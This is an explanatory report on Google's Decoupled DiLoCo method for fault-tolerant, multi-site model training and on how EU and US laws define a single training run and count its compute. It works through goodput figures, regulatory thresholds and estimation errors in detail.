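The team wanted to know how the method would perform on more than a million chips, but trained on only thousands. It used a simulator to generate a schedule of failures for a much larger machine and applied that schedule to the real training runs. When a simulated chip failed, its whole slice dropped out and the real run continued with a smaller batch.

The simulator assumed that each chip fails once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, that means one fails about every 26 seconds. The team calls this rate aggressive, but it is plausible. At that rate, ten v5p pods would have about ten failures an hour, and Google reported several an hour during the training of Gemini 2.5.

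The simulated goodput depended heavily on the number of learners:

| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism without elasticity | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Elastic data parallelism | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 learners | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Eight learners with 150,000 chips each, or 1.2 million in total, achieve the same goodput as one elastic group of 150,000 chips, because a failure interrupts only the learner it hits. A job that needs 100 days of uninterrupted computing would take about 114 days at 88% goodput and 172 days at 58%.

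*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, compares the 88% with 27%, the figure for data parallelism without elasticity. The figure with elasticity, 58%, is the better baseline because Google already used elasticity for Gemini 2.5.

High goodput is of little use if the resulting model is worse. The comparison that took the most compute used a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, under the failures expected with 1.2 million chips. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, while elastic data parallelism averaged 69.7 and 59.4.

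In shorter runs without failures, models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo did slightly worse on image tests than models trained with data parallelism. A 9-billion-parameter model, the largest in the benchmark comparisons, scored 55.3 with Decoupled DiLoCo and 56.2 with data parallelism. When a 5-billion-parameter model was trained on 72 billion tokens, data parallelism scored higher on all seven image tests, by an average of about two points. Longer training seems to close the gap. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on 1.3 trillion tokens scored 52.1 with Decoupled DiLoCo and 50.6 with data parallelism.

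The team also gave three of the 5-billion-parameter models the same post-training. The two Decoupled DiLoCo models scored about 3 points lower than the data-parallel one on a knowledge test, but 5 and 12 points higher on school mathematics. The scores vary so much that the comparison could easily miss a small loss of quality.

### Mixed chips and borrowed capacity

Learners can use different hardware because they need not keep pace with each other. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model with four learners on each of two TPU generations. These are v5e and v5p in the paper's text, but v6e and v5p in its results table and in Google's announcement. The slowest learner was 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added random speed differences of 10%.

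| Rule for the syncer | Goodput | Text tests | Image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for one learner | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for one learner, then use the grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, the syncer mostly merged one learner at a time, and the model was clearly worse. Waiting briefly for other learners restored the model's quality without reducing goodput.

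A developer can also add learners for a few hours when chips elsewhere are idle. In one experiment, a run with four learners grew to 16 for the part of training that used half its compute. This cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% for data parallelism with the same extra chips. With only one extra learner, Decoupled DiLoCo still cut training time by 10%, while data parallelism became 7% slower because bringing in the new chips took time. The sites in a run can therefore change from day to day.

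### A run across four regions

The experiments above mostly tested failures and speed differences. In another test, the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model using eight learners in four regions of the United States, with one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. According to Douillard, the links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can provide.

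The learners ran at about the same speed as they did in a single data centre. By Douillard's account, synchronous training over the same links was more than 20 times slower. The sizes of the transfers explain most of the difference. Each of the model's 24 fragments is 8 gigabits and takes 1.6 to 4 seconds to send over such a link. Synchronous training has to send the full 192-gigabit gradient at every step, which takes 38 to 96 seconds.

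The Decoupled DiLoCo Team calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a developer planning a large synchronous run would arrange better links in advance. But developers can now join distant sites without arranging such links, so outsiders can no longer rely on large fibre purchases as a sign that a company trains models across several sites.

A chart in Google's announcement also shows that data parallelism requires 198 gigabits per second of bandwidth and Decoupled DiLoCo 0.84. These numbers come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model in eight data centres with one-second steps. Sending one fragment at a time reduces the required bandwidth by a factor of 24, allowing more time for each transfer reduces it by about 2.5, and using 4-bit numbers reduces it by 4.

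### The distance to frontier scale

Training the 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, by the formula 6ND. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 330 times that amount, California's is about 3,300 times, and Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini 2.5 is 1,700 to 17,000 times. The published tests of Decoupled DiLoCo therefore simulate the failure rates of a frontier run but use far less compute.

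There is some reason to expect the method to scale. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) examines how DiLoCo behaves as models grow, and the Decoupled DiLoCo Team reports the same predictable improvement with model size, batch size and amount of data. In tests of Streaming DiLoCo, the version that exchanged every 100 steps was slightly worse than data parallelism on the smallest models, but its loss fell a little faster as the models grew. Each step also takes longer to compute in larger models, which leaves more time for each transfer.

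Not everyone has matched Google's results. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) tried a variant of DiLoCo with nanochat, an open-source program for training a small chatbot for about $100. Their model was worse than one trained with data parallelism, and post-training did not make up the difference. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team takes this as a sign that the method has to match data parallelism during pre-training. The test was far smaller than a frontier run, but it suggests that implementation details matter.

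The largest public examples come from outside Google. In 2024, other researchers used DiLoCo to train a 10-billion-parameter model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, with participants who did not have to trust one another. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team lists this method among the variants of DiLoCo. Training a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, some 20 times the compute of Google's trillion-token experiment and a sixteenth of the EU's threshold.

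Google's learners all belonged to one company, which could account for the whole run. Many separate participants supplied the machines for Covenant-72B, so it is less obvious who should report the total compute, or whether their learners legally count as a single run.

Douillard considers Decoupled DiLoCo practical for production-level pre-training, but there seems to be no public confirmation that Google has used it for Gemini 4 or any other Gemini model.

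### Reinforcement learning across sites

Reinforcement learning is easier to divide across sites than pre-training, because only the pods that update the weights (the trainers) have to exchange gradients. A developer can keep the trainers at one site and put the pods that produce attempts (the generators) elsewhere.

The attempts contain little data. Suppose the trainers use 10,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each for one update. At 8 bytes per token, enough for the token and the probability the model gave it, the attempts total 800 megabytes, which a 10-gigabit link can carry in less than a second. Sending the weights of a trillion-parameter model the other way takes 27 minutes over the same link.

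In a strictly alternating scheme, everyone would wait for that transfer. In an asynchronous one, the generators carry on with the old weights until the new ones arrive. The attempts then come from a slightly older model than the one in training. Trainers can correct for this by multiplying an attempt's influence by

r = p_new / p_old

where p_old is the probability that the older model gave to a token and p_new the probability under the current one. If the older model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.3, the token counts 1.5 times. The correction becomes erratic when the two versions differ too much, so the age of the generators' weights sets a limit on how slow the link can be.

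Even within one data centre, strict alternation between generation and training wastes a lot of capacity. Tarre (2026), in *Google Cloud time-slices accelerators for RL training*, reports that in many systems the generators stand idle while the trainers work, and vice versa. Google Cloud's software saves the state of a paused job and lends its chips to another reinforcement learning job. In early tests, this raised the share of time the chips were busy from about 40% to 70%. The tests covered jobs that share hardware rather than jobs spread across sites, but sharing chips complicates the records in either case, because one chip may work for two training runs within the same hour.

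A site that only generates attempts needs a copy of the weights, but no gradients or optimiser state. If someone shuts it down, the trainers receive fewer attempts but can continue with those from other sites. Shutting down the trainers stops the learning, although the generators can keep running the last version of the model they received.

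## What counts as a single training run

A training run is easy to identify when one pod trains a model from start to finish, but its boundaries are less clear-cut when learners join and leave, generators run at other sites, or the machines have several owners. Two pieces of work might count as part of the same run because they share a location, time period, controlling program or operator, or because they contribute to the same final weights.

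The best criterion for a single training run depends on its purpose. Lawmakers use training compute as a rough sign of what a model can do, so a good criterion for a compute threshold counts all the work that shaped one model as one run and leaves out everything else.

### Five criteria and eight cases

The table below shows whether each criterion would count the work in each case together. The right answer is yes for the first seven cases, because they concern work on one model, and no for the last, which is a control.

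| Case | Same place | Same time | Same program | Same operator | Same weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pods in lockstep at different sites | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learners at several sites that join and leave | No | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restart from an old checkpoint three months later | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Branches trained at different sites and times, then merged | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
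| Pods at another site that generate attempts under their own program | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Two companies that each train a part, one after the other | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning of another firm's model | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Two unrelated models on one pod | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Location is the weakest criterion for deciding what counts as a single run. It would split the training of Gemini 2.5 into one run per data centre, although the pods averaged their gradients at every step. It would also count unrelated jobs in the same building as one run.

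Defining a single run by when training happens works for pods in lockstep but fails when training pauses. A developer could stop a run at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, then resume from the checkpoint three months later and add another 5 × 10^25. Judged by time, these are two runs, each below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but training the finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The controlling program comes closest to what engineers usually mean by a run, and it matters to anyone who wants to pause a run. But counting runs by their controlling programs makes the count depend too much on the choice of software, since a developer can start a multi-pod job with a separate process on every host. An engineer who restarts the controller after a crash would also begin a new run by this definition.

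The operator criterion gets five of the seven cases right. It fails when companies share the work, and it cannot separate the many models that a large company trains at once. It is also ambiguous when the data centre and the model belong to different companies.

The weights criterion does best, with only one wrong answer. To apply it, an accountant starts from the finished model, traces the checkpoints it came from, and adds up the compute of every update along the way, counting each update once. Take a base model that cost 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer copies it to four sites, trains each copy with another 3 × 10^24 FLOP and averages the four sets of weights. No branch has more than 8 × 10^24 FLOP behind it, but the merged model has

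5 × 10^24 + 4 × (3 × 10^24) = 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Adding up the four branch totals instead would give 3.2 × 10^25, because the base would count four times.

### Where the weights criterion needs help

The weights criterion gets only one case wrong, but that case matters for reinforcement learning because generator pods never update any weights. If a model uses N parameters per token, generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and learning from it takes about 6N. If the developer generates ten attempts for every one it trains on, each token used for training requires 20N FLOP of generation and 6N of learning, so counting only weight updates would miss 77% of the compute.

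A workable rule counts all the compute used to train a model's weights, including any earlier training they build on, plus the compute used to generate the model's training data. It leaves out the compute used to train the older models that generated the data. If that counted too, so could the compute behind those models' own training data, and so on. Since the public internet is full of text from language models, the total for a new model could soon include much of the industry's past computation.

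Discarded steps are a smaller problem. When a developer returns to an old checkpoint, the steps taken after that checkpoint don't contribute to the final weights. At Gemini 2.5's rate of 4.5% for repeats and rollbacks, a run whose surviving steps total 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP would have used about 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP in all, so whether the model crosses California's threshold could depend on whether discarded steps count.

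Compute totals for different models can also overlap. If three models start from the same base model, the compute used to train that base counts towards all three totals, so their sum exceeds the compute actually used. Counting it each time is correct for judging each model but misleading for anyone reconciling the totals with a data centre's records.

Finally, the weights do not determine who has to report the total. Two companies that each do part of the training look much the same on the machines as a company fine-tuning another firm's model, because in both cases weights arrive from elsewhere and training continues. The cases differ in whether the companies have an agreement. A law therefore needs the weights criterion to decide what counts and some version of the operator criterion to decide who is responsible.

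### Distributed and decentralised training

Some runs have no single operator. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) argues that policy debates often confuse two kinds of training across many locations. In distributed training, one central entity coordinates distant pools of compute. In decentralised training, a community supplies the machines and no central entity coordinates them. Both kinds use the same methods for reducing communication, including DiLoCo.

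OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is an example of distributed training, and INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model with many contributors, is an example of decentralised training. xAI's Grok 3 is neither, because one company trained it in one place.

Multi-pod TPU runs are of the first kind, because one company chooses the data, assigns the pods and owns the resulting weights, even if the pods are a thousand kilometres apart. This is also true of Decoupled DiLoCo, since Google runs both the learners and the syncer. If all the pods are at one site, the run is simply centralised in this scheme.

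In practice, the line between the two kinds is less sharp. Kryś and colleagues distinguish algorithmic centralisation, where a single server synchronises the copies of the model, from operational centralisation, where an organisation assigns work to the machines and monitors them. A fully decentralised run would have neither. New machines could join without anyone's approval, and participants would check one another's work cryptographically. As of mid-2025, no training protocol had achieved this, although the startup Prime Intellect had made it a goal.

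A decentralised run still produces one set of weights, so it has a definite total of training compute. But perhaps nobody keeps a full record of that compute or has a legal duty to report it.

A developer doing distributed training could create the same ambiguity on purpose by renting chips from several cloud companies and running one learner with each, so that every company sees only a small job. This is called compute structuring. Kryś and colleagues expect low-communication methods to make it easier, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. The weights criterion gives the right total here if someone can discover that the jobs are connected.

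### Cumulative compute under the EU AI Act

The EU's threshold applies to a model. Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Under Recital 111, the count covers work meant to make the model more capable before deployment, which includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data as well as pre-training.

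The details are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). These are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. As a general rule, it wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. That includes:

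- every computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters
- the generation of synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the provider throws away
- the training of any weights that the provider merges into the model or uses as its starting point.

If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. The guidelines do not mention reinforcement-learning attempts by name, but this rule seems to cover them, so the total should include compute from the pods that generate them, wherever those pods are.

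The Commission does not require providers to count evaluations, failed experiments that only added to the staff's knowledge, or the training of separate reward models that score a model's attempts. Providers also don't have to count publicly accessible synthetic data, because they may be unable to tell it from other public data.

The most consequential exclusion is that when a developer distills a model, training it to imitate a "parent" model, the compute used to train the parent need not count. If the parent took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the developer uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to distill it into a smaller model, the smaller model can stay below the threshold despite having learned from a much larger one. This resembles the rule of tracing data back only one step. The exclusion keeps the count manageable but weakens the link between compute and capability.

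The Commission also interprets "a model" broadly. A model begins with the large pre-training run, and everything the same provider later does to it belongs to the same model. A restart, a new round of reinforcement learning or an update after release does not reset the compute count. The guidelines seem to leave open how to treat several versions that a provider develops from one base, particularly whether their compute should be added together.

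Providers have to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks and give the figure to two significant digits. If it does not, they must track their actual and expected compute use during and after training, in case the model crosses the threshold later.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can adjust the threshold, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's priorities for 2026.

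### Modified models and shared projects in the EU

A company that significantly modifies another firm's model becomes the provider of the modified version. As a guide, the Commission counts a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

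According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning stays below the one-third limit, and a company that exceeds it only has to document its own changes and new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes the new one does too, and the company takes on the additional duties for such models.

The one-third test can leave a gap. Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and company B then adds 2.5 × 10^24. The resulting model's total under the weights criterion is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. But B added only 31% of the original amount, so B is not a provider under the Commission's guide, and A's own model remains below the threshold. The test is only indicative, and the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds. Without such a decision, it is unclear who would have to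 give notice.

Responsibility for a joint project is easier to assign when the project has a leader. If company B develops a model on behalf of company A, and A puts it on the market, A is the provider and is responsible for the whole model. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it can be the consortium itself, and the Commission decides case by case. This approach works for distributed training but offers little guidance on a decentralised run without a coordinator.

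### The American laws and the federal bill

The figure of 10^26 operations entered American policy through President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Several states have since adopted the figure.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the text reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack. The total includes the "original training run" and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model.

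California's statute does not define "original training run." The wording clearly covers a developer that trains a model in several stages, even if the pods are in different places. It is less clear whether the wording covers the computing used to generate synthetic data before training begins, which the EU's guidelines expressly include. California's count may be broader than the EU's on discarded steps, since the computing for a run could naturally include steps that the developer later rolled back.

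A company that uses 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune another firm's frontier model probably has no duties as a frontier developer. The definition of a frontier *model* could be read to include the original training run, no matter who conducted it. But a frontier *developer* is a person who "has used, or intends to use" 10^26 FLOP to train the model, and the company has not used that much itself.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered a model created by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

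New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition of training compute as California's law. Governor Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and amendments on 27 March 2026, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). An Illinois law that also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations takes effect the same day (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

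The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill with the amendments, defines "person" to include a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert". If two companies agree to train half a model each, using 6 × 10^25 FLOP apiece, New York could treat them as one developer that used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. California's statute has no comparable clause in its definitions. Both texts count affiliated companies' revenue together, but neither expressly does so for compute.

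The main federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Six members from both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still listed no further action in September. The bill again uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the total as the original training run plus any later "substantial modification".

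That term causes a problem because the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Those changes may take hardly any training compute. But a developer might also continue pre-training an old model on new text for another 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is neither reinforcement learning nor a change in deployment. A regulator might call this fine-tuning, but California's broader phrase, "other material modifications", covers it more clearly. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write more detailed criteria.

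The bill also defines a developer differently from California's and New York's laws. It covers an entity that has trained or started to train a frontier model, but leaves out the words "intends to use". This omission makes it harder to tell whether a developer is covered in the first weeks of a run, when the total compute used is still far below 10^26 operations.

Under the bill, the department could raise the threshold but not lower it. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models, and raising it would make that worse. The EU can lower its own threshold as well as raise it.

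### When a developer adds pods halfway

All these laws attach duties to a model or its developer, and the number of pods does not affect the total. A rule could instead apply to a run, as a permit applies to one job. The two approaches give different results when a run grows.

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP on four Ironwood pods. At 40% of peak speed, this takes about 27 days. Halfway through, four more pods become available. If the developer keeps to the planned amount of text, the extra pods shorten training to about 20 days, and the total remains 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

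But the developer might keep the original end date and train on more text. The eight pods then perform another 8 × 10^25 FLOP in the second half, so the total becomes

4 × 10^25 + 8 × 10^25 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

Training passes 10^26 operations on about day 24. Under California's definition, however, the company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it decides on the longer run, because intending to use that much compute is enough. In the EU, it would have had to notify the Commission before training started, because even the original plan was eight times the EU threshold.

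Under a rule for runs, the outcome could depend on how the developer brings in the new pods. If the developer stops the first job and starts a second from the checkpoint, there are two runs of 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP, both below 10^26. A legislator could prevent this by defining a run by the weights it trains, but that would in effect be a rule for models.

A rule for runs could require a report whenever a developer adds a pod or a site, or starts again from an old checkpoint, while there is still time to act. The definitions in the laws above have no such trigger. A company could double the size of a run or move half of it to another state without affecting whether the model is covered, as long as its estimate of the total stayed the same.

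## Measuring the compute of a run spread over several pods

Someone has to calculate the training compute whether a law applies to models or to runs. The architecture method calculates how many operations the training needs from the size of the model and the amount of data. The hardware method calculates how many operations the chips performed from their number, speed and running time. A developer with complete records can use both methods and compare the results, which exposes many mistakes.

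### Two formulas

For most language models, the architecture method is the formula 6ND, or six times the active parameters times the training tokens, which is usually accurate enough. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's research centre, tested it on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation that allows for the very long texts in about 5% of the training.

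For the hardware method, the European Commission (2025) gives this formula in the annex to its guidelines:

C = n × L × H × U

Here n is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the average utilisation, which is the share of the peak speed that the chips reached. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

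Utilisation is the hardest of the four to estimate. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models. The usual measure compares the operations the model required with those the chips could have performed at full speed. But developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. The Commission does not require providers to count this repeated work. A developer who measures how busy the chips were will include it, and repeating the whole forward pass adds 2N operations per token to the usual 6N, which raises the total by a third.

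Providers may use either method, or another one, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. The margin matters near a threshold. For example, an estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would be acceptable even if the true total were 1.04 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members include Google, gives similar advice. Its 2024 *Issue Brief* recommends counting all operations equally, whatever the number format, and leaving out recomputation and discarded branches. It accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Stanford University's transparency index still used the brief as a reference in December 2025. There is no official European standard to replace it. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission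 had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

The Forum considers the architecture method more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, because it works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. However, the hardware method cannot separate the operations of two jobs that share the same chips.

### A run on four Ironwood pods

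Suppose a developer trains a model on three Ironwood pods for 90 days and adds a fourth pod for the last 70 days. Goodput is 93%, as in Google's run for Gemini 2.5, and utilisation is 40% while the pods are training.

- pod-days: 3 × 90 + 70 = 340
- compute per pod and day: 2.126 × 10^19 FLOP/s (the pod's peak speed) × 86,400 seconds × 0.40 × 0.93 ≈ 6.83 × 10^23 FLOP
- whole run: 340 × 6.83 × 10^23 ≈ 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP

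The first three pods each contribute about 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the fourth contributes 4.8 × 10^25. No single pod's log records as much as California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the whole run used more than twice that amount.

The Commission's formula has no term for goodput, so the developer has to include it in the duration or the utilisation. In this example, the 40% applies only to the time when the pods are training. If the developer had averaged utilisation over all 90 days, including the interruptions, multiplying by goodput would count the lost time twice and make the total 7% too low.

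The architecture method provides a check. If the model has 10^12 active parameters and the developer trains it on 39 trillion tokens, the compute is

6 × 10^12 × 3.9 × 10^13 ≈ 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP

Real estimates rarely match this well. Erben and colleagues cite earlier research in which the two methods usually agreed but could differ by up to a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. They suggest that a regulator should require both estimates and treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of non-compliance.

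That test is so loose that the developer in this example could pair the correct hardware estimate with an architecture estimate of 3 × 10^25 and still pass. Erben and colleagues also propose basing the final figure on the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which lies closer to the lower one. Here it would be 5.3 × 10^25, about half of California's threshold. A regulator would need to set a much narrower tolerance or ask for the inputs behind both estimates.

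### Errors that come with several pods

Both formulas still work when a run covers several pods, but there are more ways to enter the wrong numbers. The table shows how some of these mistakes would change the total in the four-pod example.

| Mistake | Effect on the total |
|---|---|
| Counting repeated and rolled-back steps where the law excludes them | 5% too high |
| Counting all four pods for the full 90 days | 6% too high |
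| Treating the fourth pod as Ironwood when it is a TPU v5p pod | 20% too high |
| Leaving out the fourth pod because another company owns it | 21% too low |
| Combining BF16 utilisation with the FP8 peak speed | Twice the true figure |
| Combining FP8 utilisation with the BF16 peak speed | Half the true figure |
| Adding up four logs that each give the whole run's tokens | Four times the true figure |

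The figure for repeated steps assumes the same rate as in Gemini 2.5, about 4.5% of all computed steps. Hardware records include these steps, but a count of the tokens behind the final weights leaves them out. In a run of this size, the difference is 10^25 FLOP, equal to the EU's threshold. The two measures also differ when a learner fails before sending its latest updates, because its chips did work that never reached the shared model.

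Number formats cause the largest errors in the hardware method. Ironwood's FP8 peak is twice its BF16 peak, so the same real speed can be 40% of the BF16 peak and 20% of the FP8 peak. When jobs with different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the shortest format, so that any error overstates the compute.

Averaging utilisation across pods can give the wrong total compute when the pods differ in speed. Suppose an Ironwood pod runs at 30% utilisation and a v5p pod at 50%. The plain average is 40%, but applying it to their combined peak speed overstates the compute by 20%, because the Ironwood pod is about five times as fast. If the faster pod had the higher utilisation, the plain average would give too low a total. A developer can avoid this error by calculating each pod's compute separately. A pod's recorded utilisation may still be too high if it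 covers only the time when the chips are computing and leaves out the time spent waiting for other pods.

When learners join and leave during a run, the number of chips may change many times a day. Counting a learner as present throughout makes the total too high, and counting only the learners present at the end makes it too low if some have left. Erben and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. Applying the Commission's formula to every interval between failures would mean more than 4,000 calculations in 90 days. They suggest that regulators instead accept average participation, average utilisation and total running time. Adding up the hours each chip worked would be even simpler.

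Compute used on other companies' chips is easy to miss, and leaving it out makes the total too low. A developer that rents a pod can ask for its running time or work it out from the bill. But if it buys synthetic data from another company's model over the internet, it usually doesn't know which chips were used or how many parameters the model has, so neither formula works.

Double counting makes the total too high. It can happen when a cloud company and its customer both report the same pod, or when software lists processor cores instead of chips. Every training TPU has two main cores, so multiplying the number of cores by the peak speed of a whole chip doubles the result.

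### When a developer knows the total

Under Article 52(1) of the AI Act, the two weeks for notifying the Commission begin as soon as it becomes known that a model will meet the threshold. In the four-pod example, the model passes the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP on day 5 and reaches 10^26 FLOP on day 42. If the two weeks began only when the model crossed the EU threshold, the Commission might not hear of it until day 19.

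In practice, the developer of such a large model knows much earlier, because companies reserve chips before they start a large run. Erben and colleagues describe how the uncertainty shrinks in the months before a typical run:

| Stage | Time before training | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3 to 12 months | Approximate model size and the most compute available |
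| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months | Rough number of parameters and amount of data |
| Testing on smaller models | 2 to 6 weeks | An estimate based on experiments |
| Committing the chips | Days to 2 weeks | The final configuration |

They recommend notification at the last of these stages, when the estimate is reliable but the developer has not yet used most of the compute. This leaves regulators little time to prepare. For a run planned at 23 times the EU threshold, though, even the rough estimate made months earlier would be enough to show that the run will exceed it.

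A developer that relies on borrowed pods may not know in advance how many it will get. The architecture method is better for planning such a run, because the number of parameters and tokens determines the compute whichever pods are used. Continuous training is harder to fit into the rules, because a developer that keeps updating a model without a fixed end doesn't commit to the total compute at any single moment. Erben and colleagues suggest that notification in such cases should depend on whether the developer expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

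The notification has to include the estimate and describe how the provider arrived at it. A provider that uses the architecture method may therefore not need to mention its pods. Erben and colleagues would also ask for the number and type of chips in each training phase, the expected utilisation and failure rates, and possibly details of the network if the run covers several locations. A regulator would learn from the network details that the run used more than one site.

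A provider can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the provider bears the burden of proof. Before training, it can offer only forecasts and comparisons with older models as evidence.

### What developers disclose to the public

A notification goes to the Commission, and much less information reaches the public. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they publish about their models. In the December 2025 edition, Google received a point on only one of the five compute items for Gemini 2.5, for stating that it used its own chips. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* shows that the company did not disclose:

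- the compute of the final training run
- the total including experiments
- the training time
- the number of TPUs.

Google also kept the amount of training data and the model's size to itself, so outsiders lack essential inputs for both formulas.

Google explained that the number of FLOP, combined with other details, could reveal its approach to competitors and help attackers. This concern has some merit, since anyone who knows the compute and the number of tokens can use 6ND to calculate the number of active parameters. But the index requires only one significant digit, and a company gets credit for the compute figure even if it keeps the number of tokens secret.

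Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro does not supply the missing information either. Companies that release their weights have sometimes disclosed more. Meta stated that it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs, and DeepSeek reported using 2,048 for V3. Erben and colleagues found that, as of 2025, DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

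For other models, policymakers and researchers often rely on Epoch AI, whose public database has more than 3,700 models, according to its *AI scaling* page. When a company has published some hardware details, Epoch AI's researchers apply the hardware formula and fill in what is missing. Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide explains that they can often guess the number format, and that they take utilisation from comparable models of the same period, typically 30% to 50%. They have few models to compare with, and in one analysis of training compute they had utilisation estimates for only 22.

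Each estimate in the database has a confidence label, which has corresponded to a 90% confidence interval since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. The uncertainty is large when a company discloses as little as Google does. Epoch AI's range for Gemini 2.5 is entirely above the EU's threshold but extends from half of California's threshold to five times that threshold. Outsiders could therefore be fairly sure that the European duties applied, but they could not tell whether the model met California's definition.

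### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Even an exact count of compute would be only a rough guide to what a model can do. Laws use compute mainly because developers can estimate it before the model exists and outsiders can in principle check it without seeing the model. In an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defended using compute but advised regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. Critics doubt that the link between compute and capability is strong enough even for this limited use.

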